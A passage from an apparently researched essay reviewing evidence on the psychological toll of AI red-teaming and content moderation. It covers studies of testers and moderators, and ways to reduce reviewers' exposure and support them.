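Kim and colleagues took the most direct measurements. Their 20 participants spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express prejudice against people like themselves, graduates of South Korea's regional universities. They answered questionnaires just before and just after the task.

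| Measure | Change | Effect size (*d*) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Rose | 1.08 | < 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | < 0.001 |
| Expecting others to look down on the group | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem (how people value their group and their place in it) | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No clear change | 0.27 | 0.241 |
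| Positive emotions | No clear change | 0.09 | 0.708 |

The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. (The paper doesn't report effect sizes for the last two measures, but they can be calculated from its test statistics.) If the changes followed a bell curve, a *d* of 1.08 would mean that about 86 per cent of people felt more distressed afterwards. But *d* doesn't measure how distressed they were. An average rise of 11 points with a standard deviation of about 10 would give this result, and so would a rise of 32 points with a standard deviation of about 30.

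With 20 people, the true effect on distress could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 1.6. Even 0.5 would be a noticeable effect for less than an hour's work. The fall in collective self-esteem is much less certain, since it would no longer be statistically significant after any standard correction for the number of measures tested.

Kim and colleagues emphasize the contrast between the two kinds of self-esteem, and suggest that participants found ways to protect their view of themselves while their view of the group got worse. That may be right, but individual self-esteem also fell slightly, and a study of this size could easily have missed a moderate fall because it has a good chance of detecting only changes of about 0.66 or more. The gap between the two falls, 0.27 and 0.47, is too small to show that the task affected one kind of self-esteem and spared the other.

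Five of the 20 participants had reactions that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's insults without contesting them. Two felt hurt and tense, as if their future might not turn out well, and two others felt drained and ashamed. One of the 20 asked to stop ten minutes before the end.

Red-teamers often found it unpleasant when their attacks succeeded. "I succeeded in the attack too well that it actually made me angry," one woman said. Several felt proud and hurt at the same time. When the chatbot refused, some were disappointed at failing but comforted by what it had written. One said she agreed with the refusals more than with the replies she was trying to get.

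One man never got the chatbot to agree that he was inferior, but he still reported shame because he had kept drawing on his own experiences to persuade it. This follows from Pendse and colleagues' argument, since he had still been arguing for the prejudice. Another participant felt guilty about inventing experiences of discrimination to make her prompts work. These are only two people, but their discomfort came from what they wrote, which a study of moderators could not have picked up.

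Participants in Kim and colleagues' study also had trouble dismissing what they read. A moderator can attribute a hateful post to one hateful person, but some participants thought the chatbot had learned what everyone privately believes. One said, "It feels like the whole world is speaking to me." Others briefly wondered whether the insults were accurate, particularly when the chatbot cited statistics or sounded confident.

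### Feeling empowered

Yet most participants viewed the session favourably, wished it had been longer and were willing to do it again. Prejudice about universities is a sensitive subject in South Korea, and some welcomed a rare chance to talk about it. Many had thought of AI only as something that helps them, and were surprised at how easily they could make it abusive. They became more sceptical of chatbots and wanted to protect other people, especially children. One compared her hurt feelings to raw material that would make AI more ethical.

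These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, particularly by anyone inclined to exclude affected people for their own good, but they don't cancel the distress. Participants described feeling empowered in the interviews, but their questionnaire scores for positive emotions did not rise. They were interviewed by the research team that had just taught them that red-teaming makes AI safer, so some may have been polite. Someone can also be upset and still want more time, perhaps because they have just worked out how to beat the chatbot and want to keep going.

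The study did not measure how long the distress lasted, and its seriousness depends on that. Participants completed the second questionnaire before they had a break, a breathing exercise and a debriefing, so the scores probably reflect distress near its worst. Nobody reported lasting distress to the researchers afterwards, but the researchers did not give participants a later questionnaire. A single session also can't show whether people get used to the work or the effects build up.

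The selection of participants could have pushed the results either way. Kim and colleagues excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, which probably left a more resilient group than an ordinary employer would recruit. But they also chose people the prejudice had already hurt, who may have reacted more strongly than other testers would.

The study had no control group, so the cause of the changes is hard to determine. Participants rated the effort required at 8.4 out of 10, and those who found the task more frustrating had larger increases in negative emotions (*r* = 0.54). Any frustrating 45-minute task might also raise distress. But it wouldn't make people think less of their university, so frustration is a poorer explanation for the changes in how participants saw their group. Even those changes may have another cause, since answering the same questions about stigma twice in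 one session may have drawn participants' attention to it.

A larger experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would randomly assign people to write attacks, read the writers' transcripts, or solve an equally frustrating puzzle with harmless content. If the writers were more distressed than the readers, authorship would matter in addition to exposure (the amount, frequency and severity of the disturbing material that people write or read). Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with 80 per cent probability would take about 64 people in each group. The researchers would also need to ask everyone about their distress again a week and a month later.

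### People who do it for a living

In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) studied people who handle harmful content as a job. In the summer of 2023, they surveyed 67 workers and interviewed 22. The workers' tasks included moderation, labelling data for AI systems, and red-teaming. Only nine survey respondents did any red-teaming, and four of those did nothing else. Seven interviewees did some, but only one did it exclusively.

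The interviews support the idea of moral injury. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce harm. One red-teamer immersed themselves in white supremacist blogs to learn how people there use language, then shared this with the team. Another preferred to work from a prepared list of prompts, partly because they could tell themselves, "I didn't come up with this." Testers in Deng and colleagues' study of personas similarly held back from writing harmful prompts in the first person.

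Some workers described symptoms that continued outside work. Two kept going over past decisions and feeling guilty about them. Another could no longer watch or listen to stories involving severe violence or danger to children, and one felt less empathy than before. But the average responses were milder. Respondents rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5, between "fair" and "good", and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point scale.

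Pendse and colleagues cite this study and press reports as evidence that red-teamers suffer from guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance. The study links moral injury to red-teaming specifically, but its figures on sleep and nightmares cover all 67 respondents, 58 of whom did no red-teaming. Those figures can't show how common the symptoms are among red-teamers, or whether red-teamers have more of them than moderators.

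Zhang and colleagues also found worse sleep among people who spent more hours a week on harmful content (*r* = 0.36) and more hours at a stretch (*r* = 0.43). Time without a break therefore accounts for at most about 18 per cent of the variation in sleep. People who sleep badly may also take longer to do their work, which would produce the same correlation. If long hours are partly to blame, red-teamers had an advantage in 2023. They typically spent 15 hours a week on harmful content and an hour and a half at a stretch, while most of the full sample spent 30 to 40 hours a week.

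That advantage may not have lasted, because demand for red-teaming has grown a great deal since 2023. The survey also reached people mainly through technology companies and their contractors, and 78 per cent of respondents were full-time employees. It therefore provides little evidence about crowdworkers, who may have nobody at work to talk to.

### The cheerful reviewers

The most positive evidence comes from Anthropic's 2022 study with crowdworkers. In a short survey, some of them rated how strongly the task they had just completed made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The highest averages were for feeling attentive (1.73) and active (1.33). The averages for feeling upset (0.31), ashamed, nervous and afraid (0.24 each) and hostile (0.16) were close to zero. One worker wrote that the tasks were "so fun".

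This survey asked about reviewing, although Pendse and colleagues describe it as a survey of red-teamers. The respondents had been reading and labelling finished conversations, most of them other people's attacks. The results therefore provide little evidence of how it feels to write an attack, which is the part of red-teaming that Pendse and colleagues worry about most.

The survey also has limits as evidence about readers. Anthropic received 49 responses from a pool of 15 people, so some answered several times. Researchers sent the survey by hand through a chat channel they shared with the workers, and replies came in irregularly. Anyone who disliked the work could have stopped doing it and dropped out of the results. The reviewers also had unusually good conditions. They earned at least $20 an hour whatever their output, could preview each conversation and skip it, and could talk to one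 another and to the researchers.

The survey shows that a small group of people can read a few hundred hostile conversations under good conditions without feeling bad right afterwards. The Korean study shows that people can feel considerably worse after less than an hour. The results are compatible because the people in the survey read text that mostly had nothing to do with them, while those in the Korean study were working to produce insults about themselves.

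### What surveys of moderators measure

Content moderators have done similar work for much longer than red-teamers, and there are many more of them. Even so, *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few recent studies that set out to measure or improve their well-being, and little agreement on what such studies should measure.

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) has one of the better samples, a survey of 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that works for the entertainment industry. On a ten-question scale of psychological distress over the past week, 24.4 per cent scored in the moderate-to-severe range, compared with 17.2 per cent in an earlier study of students. The moderators' average score was 10.7 out of 40, while a sample of the general population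 averaged 4.7.

Pendse and colleagues write that 93.1 per cent of moderators in an earlier survey had moderate to severe distress, but Spence and DeMarco put the figure for the same survey at 34.6 per cent. The original paper, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* by Spence and colleagues, confirms the lower figure. Only 6.9 per cent of respondents scored in the healthy range, so the 93.1 per cent is everyone else, including people with low or mild distress.

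| | Earlier online survey | One company's moderators |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the distress questions | 188 | 160 |
| Healthy | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| Low to mild distress | 58.5% | 51.3% |
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |

The low-to-mild range is broad. In the earlier survey, 53 per cent of respondents scored above the cutoff for clinical distress, and about 40 per cent were outside the healthy range but below that cutoff. It is wrong to call this second group moderately or severely distressed, and the 93.1 per cent figure needs correcting wherever it has been repeated.

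The earlier survey spread through social media and professional networks, so moderators whom the job had harmed may have been more willing to respond. The later one reached 80 per cent of a known workforce, which makes its 24.4 per cent a better estimate, though only for that company. Moderators there had support designed for their work, and half of the 89 who had moved from customer service said their well-being had improved. Both surveys miss people who found the job unbearable and left.

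Any such percentage depends heavily on the method of diagnosis. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) assessed 19 moderators in the United States using both questionnaires and interviews with trained clinical interviewers. The questionnaires indicated probable PTSD in five moderators, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one. Questionnaire scores suggested depression in eight, while the interviewers found a current mood disorder in three. In a separate sample of 166 moderators, mostly from Asia and Latin America, who completed only the questionnaires, 26 per cent scored above the cut-off for PTSD and 48 per cent above the cut-off for depression. If interviews lowered those figures as much as in the American sample, far fewer moderators would have a diagnosis.

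Gauthier and colleagues also interviewed 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support. They report that moderators were about eight times as likely as these workers to have a current mood disorder, but this is based on three moderators who had one and none of the other workers. If the disorders were unrelated to people's jobs, there would be a 7 per cent chance that all three cases among the 45 people were moderators.

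The difference in PTSD symptoms is less convincing than it looks, because interviewers rated symptoms only for people who had been through a qualifying trauma, and they counted exposure to disturbing material at work as one. All 19 moderators qualified, but only one person in the comparison group did, so the other 25 automatically scored zero. The moderators averaged 5.6 out of 80 and the comparison group 0.04, a very large effect size (*d* = 1.50). On the questionnaires, the two groups did not differ significantly in PTSD symptoms.

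### Is it the amount that hurts?

In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher for distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. About a third of the daily group scored below the clinical cutoff, compared with two-thirds of everyone else. Secondary trauma followed the same pattern.

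Nearly all of the increase in symptoms came with daily exposure. The difference between weekly or monthly exposure and less frequent exposure was only about 0.2 points. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, meaning that more exposure goes with more symptoms, but their figures look more like a threshold. If that holds for red-teaming, a tester who handles extreme material one day a week may be much better off than one who handles it every day. The survey can't establish this, because moderators reported their own exposure, and someone who is already struggling may find more of the same content distressing.

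Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and the number of hours a day that moderators spent on distressing content. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other survey, because most of their moderators spent about four hours a day or less on it, probably because employers limited their exposure. Comparing two hours a day with four reveals little about the effects of one hour a week or eight hours a day.

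In the earlier online survey, moderators with more daily exposure reported more distress. This link was no longer statistically significant once Spence and colleagues accounted for whether moderators talked to their colleagues about difficult content, got feedback on how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. The researchers take this to mean that good working conditions reduce the harm. It could also mean that the moderators with the most exposure tended to have the worst employers, or that heavy exposure makes people feel bad about breaks. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to follow new recruits from before their first day, which none of these studies did.

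### How far the evidence carries over

Gauthier and colleagues think red-teamers may face similar risks, but this is an inference, because they didn't study any red-teamers. Gillespie and colleagues compare red-teaming with moderation in an essay that contains no new research. The table lists the main differences between writing attacks and moderation.

| Difference | Probable effect on a red-teamer | Evidence |
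|---|---|---|
| The tester writes the harmful request | More guilt and shame | Interviews in *AURA* and the Korean study, with no comparison group |
| Generated material usually shows no real victim | Less secondary trauma | No direct comparison; the virtual-shock experiment suggests that some stress remains |
| Red-teamers spend fewer hours on it | Less exhaustion and better sleep | Nine red-teamers in 2023 |
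| Some testers can choose their subject | Less distress | None of these studies tested it |
| Testers may take a reply for society's opinion | More harm to members of the targeted group | Interviews in the Korean study |

Some of these effects would make red-teaming harder on people than moderation and others would make it easier, and no study has measured enough of them to estimate their overall effect. A manager with 20 red-teamers therefore can't reliably use Spence and DeMarco's 24.4 per cent to predict that five of them will be moderately or severely distressed. The moderation research does give good reason to expect that some people will be badly affected and many won't, and to pay particular attention to daily exposure. It contains almost nothing about moral injury from writing attacks. The evidence on that is a few dozen people's accounts and an argument by analogy, which are enough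 to justify precautions but not to estimate how many red-teamers need help.

How much red-teaming resembles content moderation depends on the job. People who grade replies or sort suspected failures read material that another person or a model has produced, much as moderators do. Surveys of moderators are therefore a better guide to grading and sorting than to writing attacks, and they become more relevant as automated attackers take over the writing.

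They may even understate the risk, because a moderator's queue contains spam and other dull material as well as horrors, while an automated grader removes most of the dull material. In the earlier example of 20,000 transcripts, 400 of which contained a violation, a person who read them in random order at six minutes each would find one violation every five hours. If the same person read only what the grader flagged, they would find nearly three an hour. If the grader wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of harmless transcripts instead of 5, they would find more than six an hour. The grader reduces the total reading time, but it also leaves far fewer harmless transcripts between violations.

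## Designing the work to limit exposure

According to Deng and colleagues, one reason for the interest in automated attacks is that they could protect red-teamers from too much harmful content. But someone still has to read the results. Feffer and colleagues had a model grade the replies in their simulation because there were too many to read by hand, yet they reviewed some of the output themselves and found accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. They think people who review automated output face exposure similar to that of people who attack by hand. They base this on their own experience and did not measure it.

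The earlier triage example shows how quickly reviewers' exposure can grow. The automated grader flagged 1,340 of 20,000 transcripts, and 360 of the flags were real violations. Suppose the subject is violent extremism and six reviewers have ten working days to read the flagged transcripts. Each reviewer reads six violations a day, or twelve if two people grade every case. With ten times as many transcripts, each would read 60 a day, or 120 with double grading.

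Six reviewers couldn't handle this workload. At six minutes per item, each would need six hours a day for 60 violations and another 16 for the false alarms. Hiring 54 more reviewers would bring each person back to six violations a day, but 60 people would then be reading about violent extremism instead of six. To reduce total exposure, the programme has to change what people read.

In *Effectiveness of psychological interventions for remote workplace trauma*, Brooks, Guruswamy and Greenberg (2026) reviewed 28 studies of people whose jobs expose them to other people's trauma. They found no demonstrated benefit from psychological screening, routine counselling or resilience programmes, and recommended that employers develop and test organisational changes. This is a further reason to start with the work itself, although the review did not search for studies of limits on exposure and so doesn't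 show that such limits work.

### Giving people less to read

The simplest way to reduce exposure is to skip tests that add almost no information. In the earlier example of 200 seeds, doubling the variants of each added 10,000 conversations but almost no information. If violations were as common as in the triage example, reviewers would have another 180 real violations to read. An organiser can also tell the attacker to move on once it has broken a scenario three times, unless someone needs a success rate for that scenario.

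Three common methods reduce how much evaluators have to read after a campaign has run. The table applies each one to the 1,340 flags, on the assumption that the flags fall into groups of five similar conversations and that a summary is enough to settle half of the cases.

| Method | Violations read in full | Per reviewer per day | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every flag | 360 | 6 | Violations that the grader passed |
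| Read one conversation from each group | 72 | 1.2 | A much worse reply in the same group |
| Read a random quarter | 90 | 1.5 | Faults that appeared only once or twice |
| Read summaries and open half of the originals | 180 | 3 | Anything the summary leaves out or softens |

Grouping works best when the conversations are near-duplicates. Of two almost identical requests, one can get a vague reply and the other working instructions, so the software should compare the replies as well as the attacks. If one reply in a group of five is far worse than the others, a reviewer who picks one at random will miss it four times out of five. The reviewer could instead read the reply that the grader scored as most harmful, which finds more of the serious failures. Compared with reading every conversation, the reviewer would then see fewer violations, but they would be more severe on average, and no one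 knows how those two changes balance out for the reviewer.

Sampling is the better choice for estimating a rate. Reviewing a random quarter of the flags would give the share that are real to within about four percentage points. The sample also needn't grow with the campaign. If there were 13,400 flags, reading 335 of them would still give the share to within about five points, and reviewers would still read about 90 violations. But sampling can miss some kinds of failure entirely. If reviewers read a quarter of the flags, a fault that appeared in only one flagged conversation has a 75 per cent chance of going unread, and one that appeared in three has about a 42 per cent chance.

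A model might summarize a conversation by writing that the chatbot praised an attack after the user claimed to be a novelist. The reviewer then opens the conversation only if the summary leaves a doubt. But a summary tends to cover what someone asked the model to look for, and it can omit other problems. At the bakery, a summary of the conversation about walnut cake could correctly report that the chatbot named the allergen and never mention the customer's tingling lips. A dry summary may also make a reply seem milder than it was. Reviewers can check for both problems by opening a random tenth of the conversations they have settled from summaries, which in this example would add about 18 violations to those they read.

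### Altering pictures and text

Employers can also make each item less vivid without reducing the number of items. Facebook, for instance, lets its moderators blur images or turn them grey. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in two studies and found that neither protected people.

In the first study, 309 people did a simulated moderation job with 32 images, 24 of them disturbing. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the images unaltered, blurred or in greyscale. Participants rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task, and all three groups felt worse by about the same amount. They then read unrelated science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind uninvited. The blurred group reported 1.42 times as many of these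 intrusive memories as the unaltered group, but the plausible range runs from 0.94 to 2.12, so blurring might make no difference or double them. People who saw blurred images said they had put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which may be why blurring didn't help.

In the second study, 365 people chose an image format for the whole task. Only 110 chose blurred or greyscale images, and about half of the other 255 said they wanted to judge accurately. Those who chose altered images believed the alteration had softened the impact, but their mood, anxiety and number of intrusive memories were no better than the others', and they found the memories more distressing. The first study is the better test, because people who are more easily upset probably chose the altered images in the second. That could explain the extra distress, but it could also hide a benefit, since the same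 people might have felt even worse with unaltered images.

Two earlier studies had more mixed results. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) studied professional moderators in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*. According to Lewitzka and colleagues, the moderators reviewed ordinary images for two weeks and then either greyscale or blurred ones for another two. Positive feelings rose with greyscale and fell with blurring, which moderators found frustrating. Everyone saw the ordinary images first, so they knew what had changed and may have expected to feel better.

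Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, gave crowdworkers nine images each and compared six designs. A blur that workers couldn't remove lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points at medium strength and 27 at full strength. When workers controlled the blur, their accuracy was close to normal. Those who adjusted it with a slider reported more positive feelings than workers who saw unblurred images, and those who revealed small areas by moving the mouse over them expected the job to be less exhausting. In the mouse-over group, 18 per cent thought the work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40 per cent of workers who saw unblurred images. But these workers had seen nine images and were imagining a whole day of the work. The study compared three adjustable designs with unblurred images on six measures of well-being, and two of the 18 comparisons were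 statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one.

None of the three papers found that blurring or greyscale reduced negative feelings, though they found benefits for positive feelings and expected exhaustion. Adjustable blur is still worth offering, because it costs little and Lewitzka and colleagues tested only fixed alterations, mostly on people who had never worked as moderators. But a programme shouldn't let reviewers review more material because they have it. More drastic changes may work better. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* reports that turning video into something like a cartoon significantly reduced moderators' negative emotions.

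Much red-teaming material is text, which can't be blurred like an image because the harm lies in its meaning. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the nearest equivalent with 80 people in South Korea, who each judged 100 news comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the comments as written. The software hid whom the comments attacked for a second group and replaced offensive words with milder ones for a third. A fourth group saw comments with both changes but could click to see the originals.

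| | Original | Target hidden | Wording softened | Both, with originals on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in mood (scale from −24 to +24) | 10.1 | 8.0 | 10.2 | 10.7 |
| Rated severity of hateful comments (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Share of decisions that were correct | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Minutes taken | 18 | 18 | 26 | 25 |

The differences in mood, fatigue and accuracy were not statistically significant. With only 20 people in each group, the study would probably have missed anything but a large effect. As with the images, people's impressions were more favourable than their scores. Three-quarters of those who read softened wording thought it had protected them.

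The lower severity ratings are a problem for red-teaming because engineers often use severity to decide which failures to fix first, so a grader who works from softened text may delay the fix for a serious one. Softening also took 44 per cent more time, which would increase the time needed for the 1,340 flags from 134 hours to about 194. An engineer can't reproduce an attack from a paraphrase, so somebody still has to handle the original wording. Hiding the target may suit reviewers who belong to the group under attack, and some of Park and colleagues' participants said it would hurt less. But it removes the fact a reviewer most needs to judge whether a remark about, say, graduates of regional universities is prejudiced.

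### Limits, breaks and rotation

Employers can also decide who reads what, when and for how long. Most rules about this are based more on custom than on tests of whether they work.

| Measure | What supports it | What it may cost in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Days without exposure | Surveys that link daily exposure to worse symptoms | A slower campaign, or more reviewers who interpret the rule differently |
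| Breaks | A survey that links long stretches to poor sleep; otherwise custom | The thread of a long conversation, if the break falls in the middle |
| Rotation between subjects | Custom | Specialist knowledge |
| Separate writers and graders | Custom, as far as well-being goes | The grader's understanding of what the writer was trying to do |
| Freedom to decline a subject | Interviews about which material upsets whom | Insight from people who know the harm at first hand |

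The best evidence is about how often people see the material. In the survey by Spence and DeMarco, symptoms were clearly worse only among moderators with daily exposure. This supports keeping some days free of it more strongly than it supports taking half an hour off every day. The six reviewers could do all their reading on four of the ten days, but each would have to read 15 violations a day. The survey can't show whether this is better than six a day for ten days, because it compared how often moderators saw distressing content, not how much they saw at a time.

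Breaks seem an obvious precaution, since Zhang and colleagues found that people who worked on harmful content for longer at a stretch slept worse. What people do in a break may matter too. In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) had 387 people, nearly all with moderation experience, judge a long series of offensive and harmless posts, with a 30-second break after every 20. During the breaks, one group saw only the words "Take a break!", while the others also saw pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes. The pictures did not reduce stress. Among people with more than two years' experience, those who saw pictures were more tired and distressed afterwards than those who saw only the words.

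This is not evidence against breaks, since all three groups had them. The groups may also have differed from the start, because a fault in the survey let participants choose among three links. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* found the opposite for video moderators, whose negative emotions fell when researchers mixed positive videos into the footage. Until someone settles the question, a programme could give reviewers time away from the screen and let them decide how to use it.

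Rotating reviewers between kinds of harmful material may not protect them. Denk-Florea, Gancz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material*, interviewed 22 staff of an English police force who examined evidence such as images of child abuse. Many said their reactions had faded with repetition. One investigator said, "I would happily eat sandwiches while doing it." After that, only unfamiliar kinds of material provoked a strong reaction. Moving a reviewer from extremism to child abuse and then to self-harm could therefore bring back the initial shock each time. But two of the staff were uneasy about feeling so little and wondered how it was affecting their sense of right and wrong, so keeping reviewers on one subject indefinitely isn't clearly kinder.

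Each new reviewer also has to learn the grading rule. If they practise on 100 transcripts and half are violations, they read 50 violations before they grade anything that counts. At six a day, that is more than eight working days of exposure. Replacing reviewers every month would therefore add a good deal of exposure, and the programme would lose people just as they were learning to recognise coded language. Regularly rotating reviewers between disturbing and harmless work avoids most of this, because they keep the same subject and rule.

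### Dividing the work

Separating writers from graders has a clear advantage for quality because testers are poor judges of their own success. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, had low agreement with the people who reviewed their conversations. The well-being argument is more speculative because it assumes that writing mainly risks guilt and shame, that bulk reading mainly risks secondary trauma, and that a person is better off facing only one of these risks.

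In practice the separation between writers and graders is never complete, because a writer has to read each reply to improve the next attack. Separating the roles also means that at least two people see every transcript where one might have been enough, and that the grader loses some context. The writer can supply this context in a sentence, such as "I was testing whether it would keep helping after I named a real mosque", which the grader can read after giving a first verdict so that it doesn't influence the score.

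Some testers found it easier to use invented characters or prepared prompts. A team could also write its most offensive seeds together, so that no one person is their author. The evidence that this kind of distance helps comes from only a few people's comments.

There is more evidence for letting staff decline a subject, although it comes only from interviews. Denk-Florea and colleagues found that staff with children had more trouble with images of child abuse. One person who had coped with such images was shaken by the suicide of someone the same age as one of their own siblings. Staff often couldn't predict what would affect them, so a form filled in when they join is not enough, and they need to be able to stop partway through a case. Employers also need spare staff to make this possible. If two of the six reviewers decline a subject, the other four each read nine violations a day instead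 of six, and a conscientious person may keep going to spare their colleagues the extra work.

The programme should also decide who doesn't need to see the material. A finding pasted in full into a team's chat channel reaches people who have no use for the details. The post could instead give a one-line description and a severity score, with a link for engineers who need the exact wording. The police staff found video with sound especially distressing, so a reviewer could start with a transcript and play the recording only if the transcript leaves doubt.

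Several of these measures can work together. Suppose the six reviewers read one conversation from each of the 268 groups of similar flags, with two people grading each conversation, and each reviewer reads on only four of the ten days. Each reviewer still sees about six violations on a reading day, but only 24 over the fortnight, compared with 120 if every flag were read twice. The reading takes a little over two hours on each of those days. However, nobody would read the other 1,072 flagged conversations. Having one person read each of a random 100 of them would add about one violation to each reviewer's reading day, and would give the team some chance of discovering that conversations within a group differ more than the software's grouping suggests.

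## Supporting testers and meeting the employer's duties

Under that plan, each reviewer still reads 24 violations in a fortnight, and any one of them may be hard to forget. A programme therefore has to look after people as well as limit what they read. The KAIST study of prejudice about regional universities is a useful model because Kim and colleagues describe their safeguards in detail, and a certified counselling psychologist helped put them in place.

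### From recruitment to aftercare

The middle column of the table shows what the researchers did. The last column suggests how an employer could adapt each safeguard to a job that lasts for months.

| Safeguard | In the KAIST study | In a job |
|---|---|---|
| Risk disclosure | The recruitment notice warned of offensive content about people's education | Name the subject, the worst material likely and the amount |
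| Trauma screening | A questionnaire ruled out people with signs such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness | Use the answers to offer support or other tasks |
| Consent | Researchers explained the risks again aloud before the session and asked people to confirm | Ask again whenever the subject changes |
| Live monitoring | People trained in counselling psychology watched for distress over a video link | Train team leaders to notice it, and give everyone someone to call |
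| Stopping | Participants could stop at any time on full pay | Pay by the hour, and never count a stop against anyone |
| Break | At least five minutes' rest, with a breathing exercise | Leave time before the next task or the journey home |
| Debriefing | Researchers explained the study's purpose and told people that discomfort was normal | Repeat it throughout the campaign |
| Counselling | Contact details for a free service, for one week | Keep the service open for months, even after a contract ends |

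(The paper calls the breathing exercise optional in one place and mandatory in another.)

The screening removed seven of the 117 people who came forward, but five of the 20 participants who passed it reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Screening therefore can't replace monitoring, and a questionnaire about past trauma may not cover the right risk factors. Participants who were happier with their university had smaller increases in distress (*r* = −0.45), though with only 20 people the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.75. An employer that rejects applicants because of a trauma questionnaire is also choosing staff by their health, which many countries restrict, and people who need the job may learn to give the answers that will get them hired.

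Live monitoring is the hardest safeguard to expand. Monitoring twenty 45-minute sessions took 15 hours, and monitoring a contest with 4,508 entrants would take thousands. Kim and colleagues admit that their methods suit a small study and suggest building safeguards into the software that testers use. For example, after each severe reply, the software could prompt the tester to choose between continuing, changing subject and stopping for the day.

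The right to stop helps people only if they can afford to use it. The KAIST participants received $38 for two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour, and would have received the full amount even if they had left after ten minutes. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 were paid per conversation, so anyone who stopped early because of the material lost income.

Training could prepare people for particular reactions. Participants had a 20-minute introduction to AI bias, but some still took the chatbot's insults for the opinion of society. Kim and colleagues recommend explaining beforehand why a model can sound authoritative when it has no grounds for what it writes, and repeating this briefly during and after the session. They also want organisers to credit testers for eliciting good replies. One man felt ashamed of trying to get the chatbot to insult him, and because it never did,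 he had also failed under the study's rules. He would still have achieved something if he had been able to submit the best refusal he received. Developers could use such examples, because participants complained that the chatbots' safe replies repeated the same few points. Organisers would still have to reward testers for finding the chatbot's failures, or they might stop looking for them.

To find out how testers are doing, programme managers should ask all of them, perhaps a week and a month after the campaign, because people who feel bad may not ask for help. The KAIST study can't show which of its safeguards worked, since every participant had all of them and answered the last questionnaire before the break.

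### Practices from other professions

At DEF CON in 2024, four red-teamers from Meta asked their audience to "be kind to your red teams!" Pendse and colleagues looked to professions with similar demands for ways to do so.

Actors use a practice called de-roling to deliberately step out of a part and remind themselves who they are without it. A red-teamer who has spent the afternoon writing as a recruiter for a racist group might log out of an account used only for that character, leave the room and call a friend. Some actors think of the character as a separate person. Pendse and colleagues suggest that a red-teamer could imagine the malicious user as someone working alongside them, which may help those who worry that a talent for attacks reveals something sinister about themselves. Actors also debrief together, and a red team could do the same by discussing how an attack felt to write as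 well as why it worked.

The case for helping testers step out of a role rests on reports of people who didn't do so. Some actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms in daily life. These reports show that a role's effects can persist, but not that logging out of an account ends them.

Therapists can develop compassion fatigue, a loss of sympathy that comes from the work, particularly when their cases are all alike and their help seems to make no difference. One recommendation for social workers is to vary the caseload. For red-teamers, alternating red-teaming with ordinary security work is safer than switching to a new kind of disturbing material, which may itself be a shock.

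Photographers and journalists who cover conflicts sometimes treat disturbing images like radiation, which does more harm as the dose builds up. They write a personal procedure for handling them, including the warning signs they tend to show in their behaviour, emotions, beliefs and bodies, such as missing deadlines, crying easily, doubting the point of journalism or feeling sick. Before starting, they may talk to someone who has seen similar material, imagine themselves coping well, or picture bulletproof glass in front of the screen. Some news organisations also employ a person who knows the work and can direct colleagues to support. Pendse and colleagues think that current or former red-teamers could fill this role part-time.

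A list of warning signs is only useful if somebody acts on it. A tester who lists "I stop sleeping" as a warning sign and later stops sleeping needs a manager who will move the work to someone else the next day. Pendse and colleagues present all these practices as proposals and call for trials of them. A large contest could run a trial cheaply by asking a randomly chosen half of its entrants to spend ten minutes stepping out of their role after each session, then asking all entrants about intrusive thoughts the next morning.

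They also recommend training people to see the work as part of a larger effort to protect others, or as "bearing witness" to harm. Many of the KAIST participants took comfort in protecting other people. But an employer can easily misuse this advice, because telling people that their work matters is much easier than fixing what they find. The paper also suggests telling each tester which findings led to a change in the model, which would be more honest.

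The schedule has to include time for such support. Grading one conversation from each of the 268 groups twice takes the six reviewers about 54 hours in total. Giving each reviewer fifteen minutes to step out of the work after each reading day adds six hours over the fortnight, and an hour's group debriefing each week adds 12, so support increases the total by a third. If the manager has promised results based on the 54 hours alone, the debriefings will probably be cut first.

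### Does resilience training work?

The longest study of training for moderators comes from TaskUs, an outsourcing company that employs them. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators who were offered the company's resilience programme. Coaches and licensed professionals ran sessions during paid hours on subjects such as calming the nervous system, and 80 to 90 per cent of staff attended.

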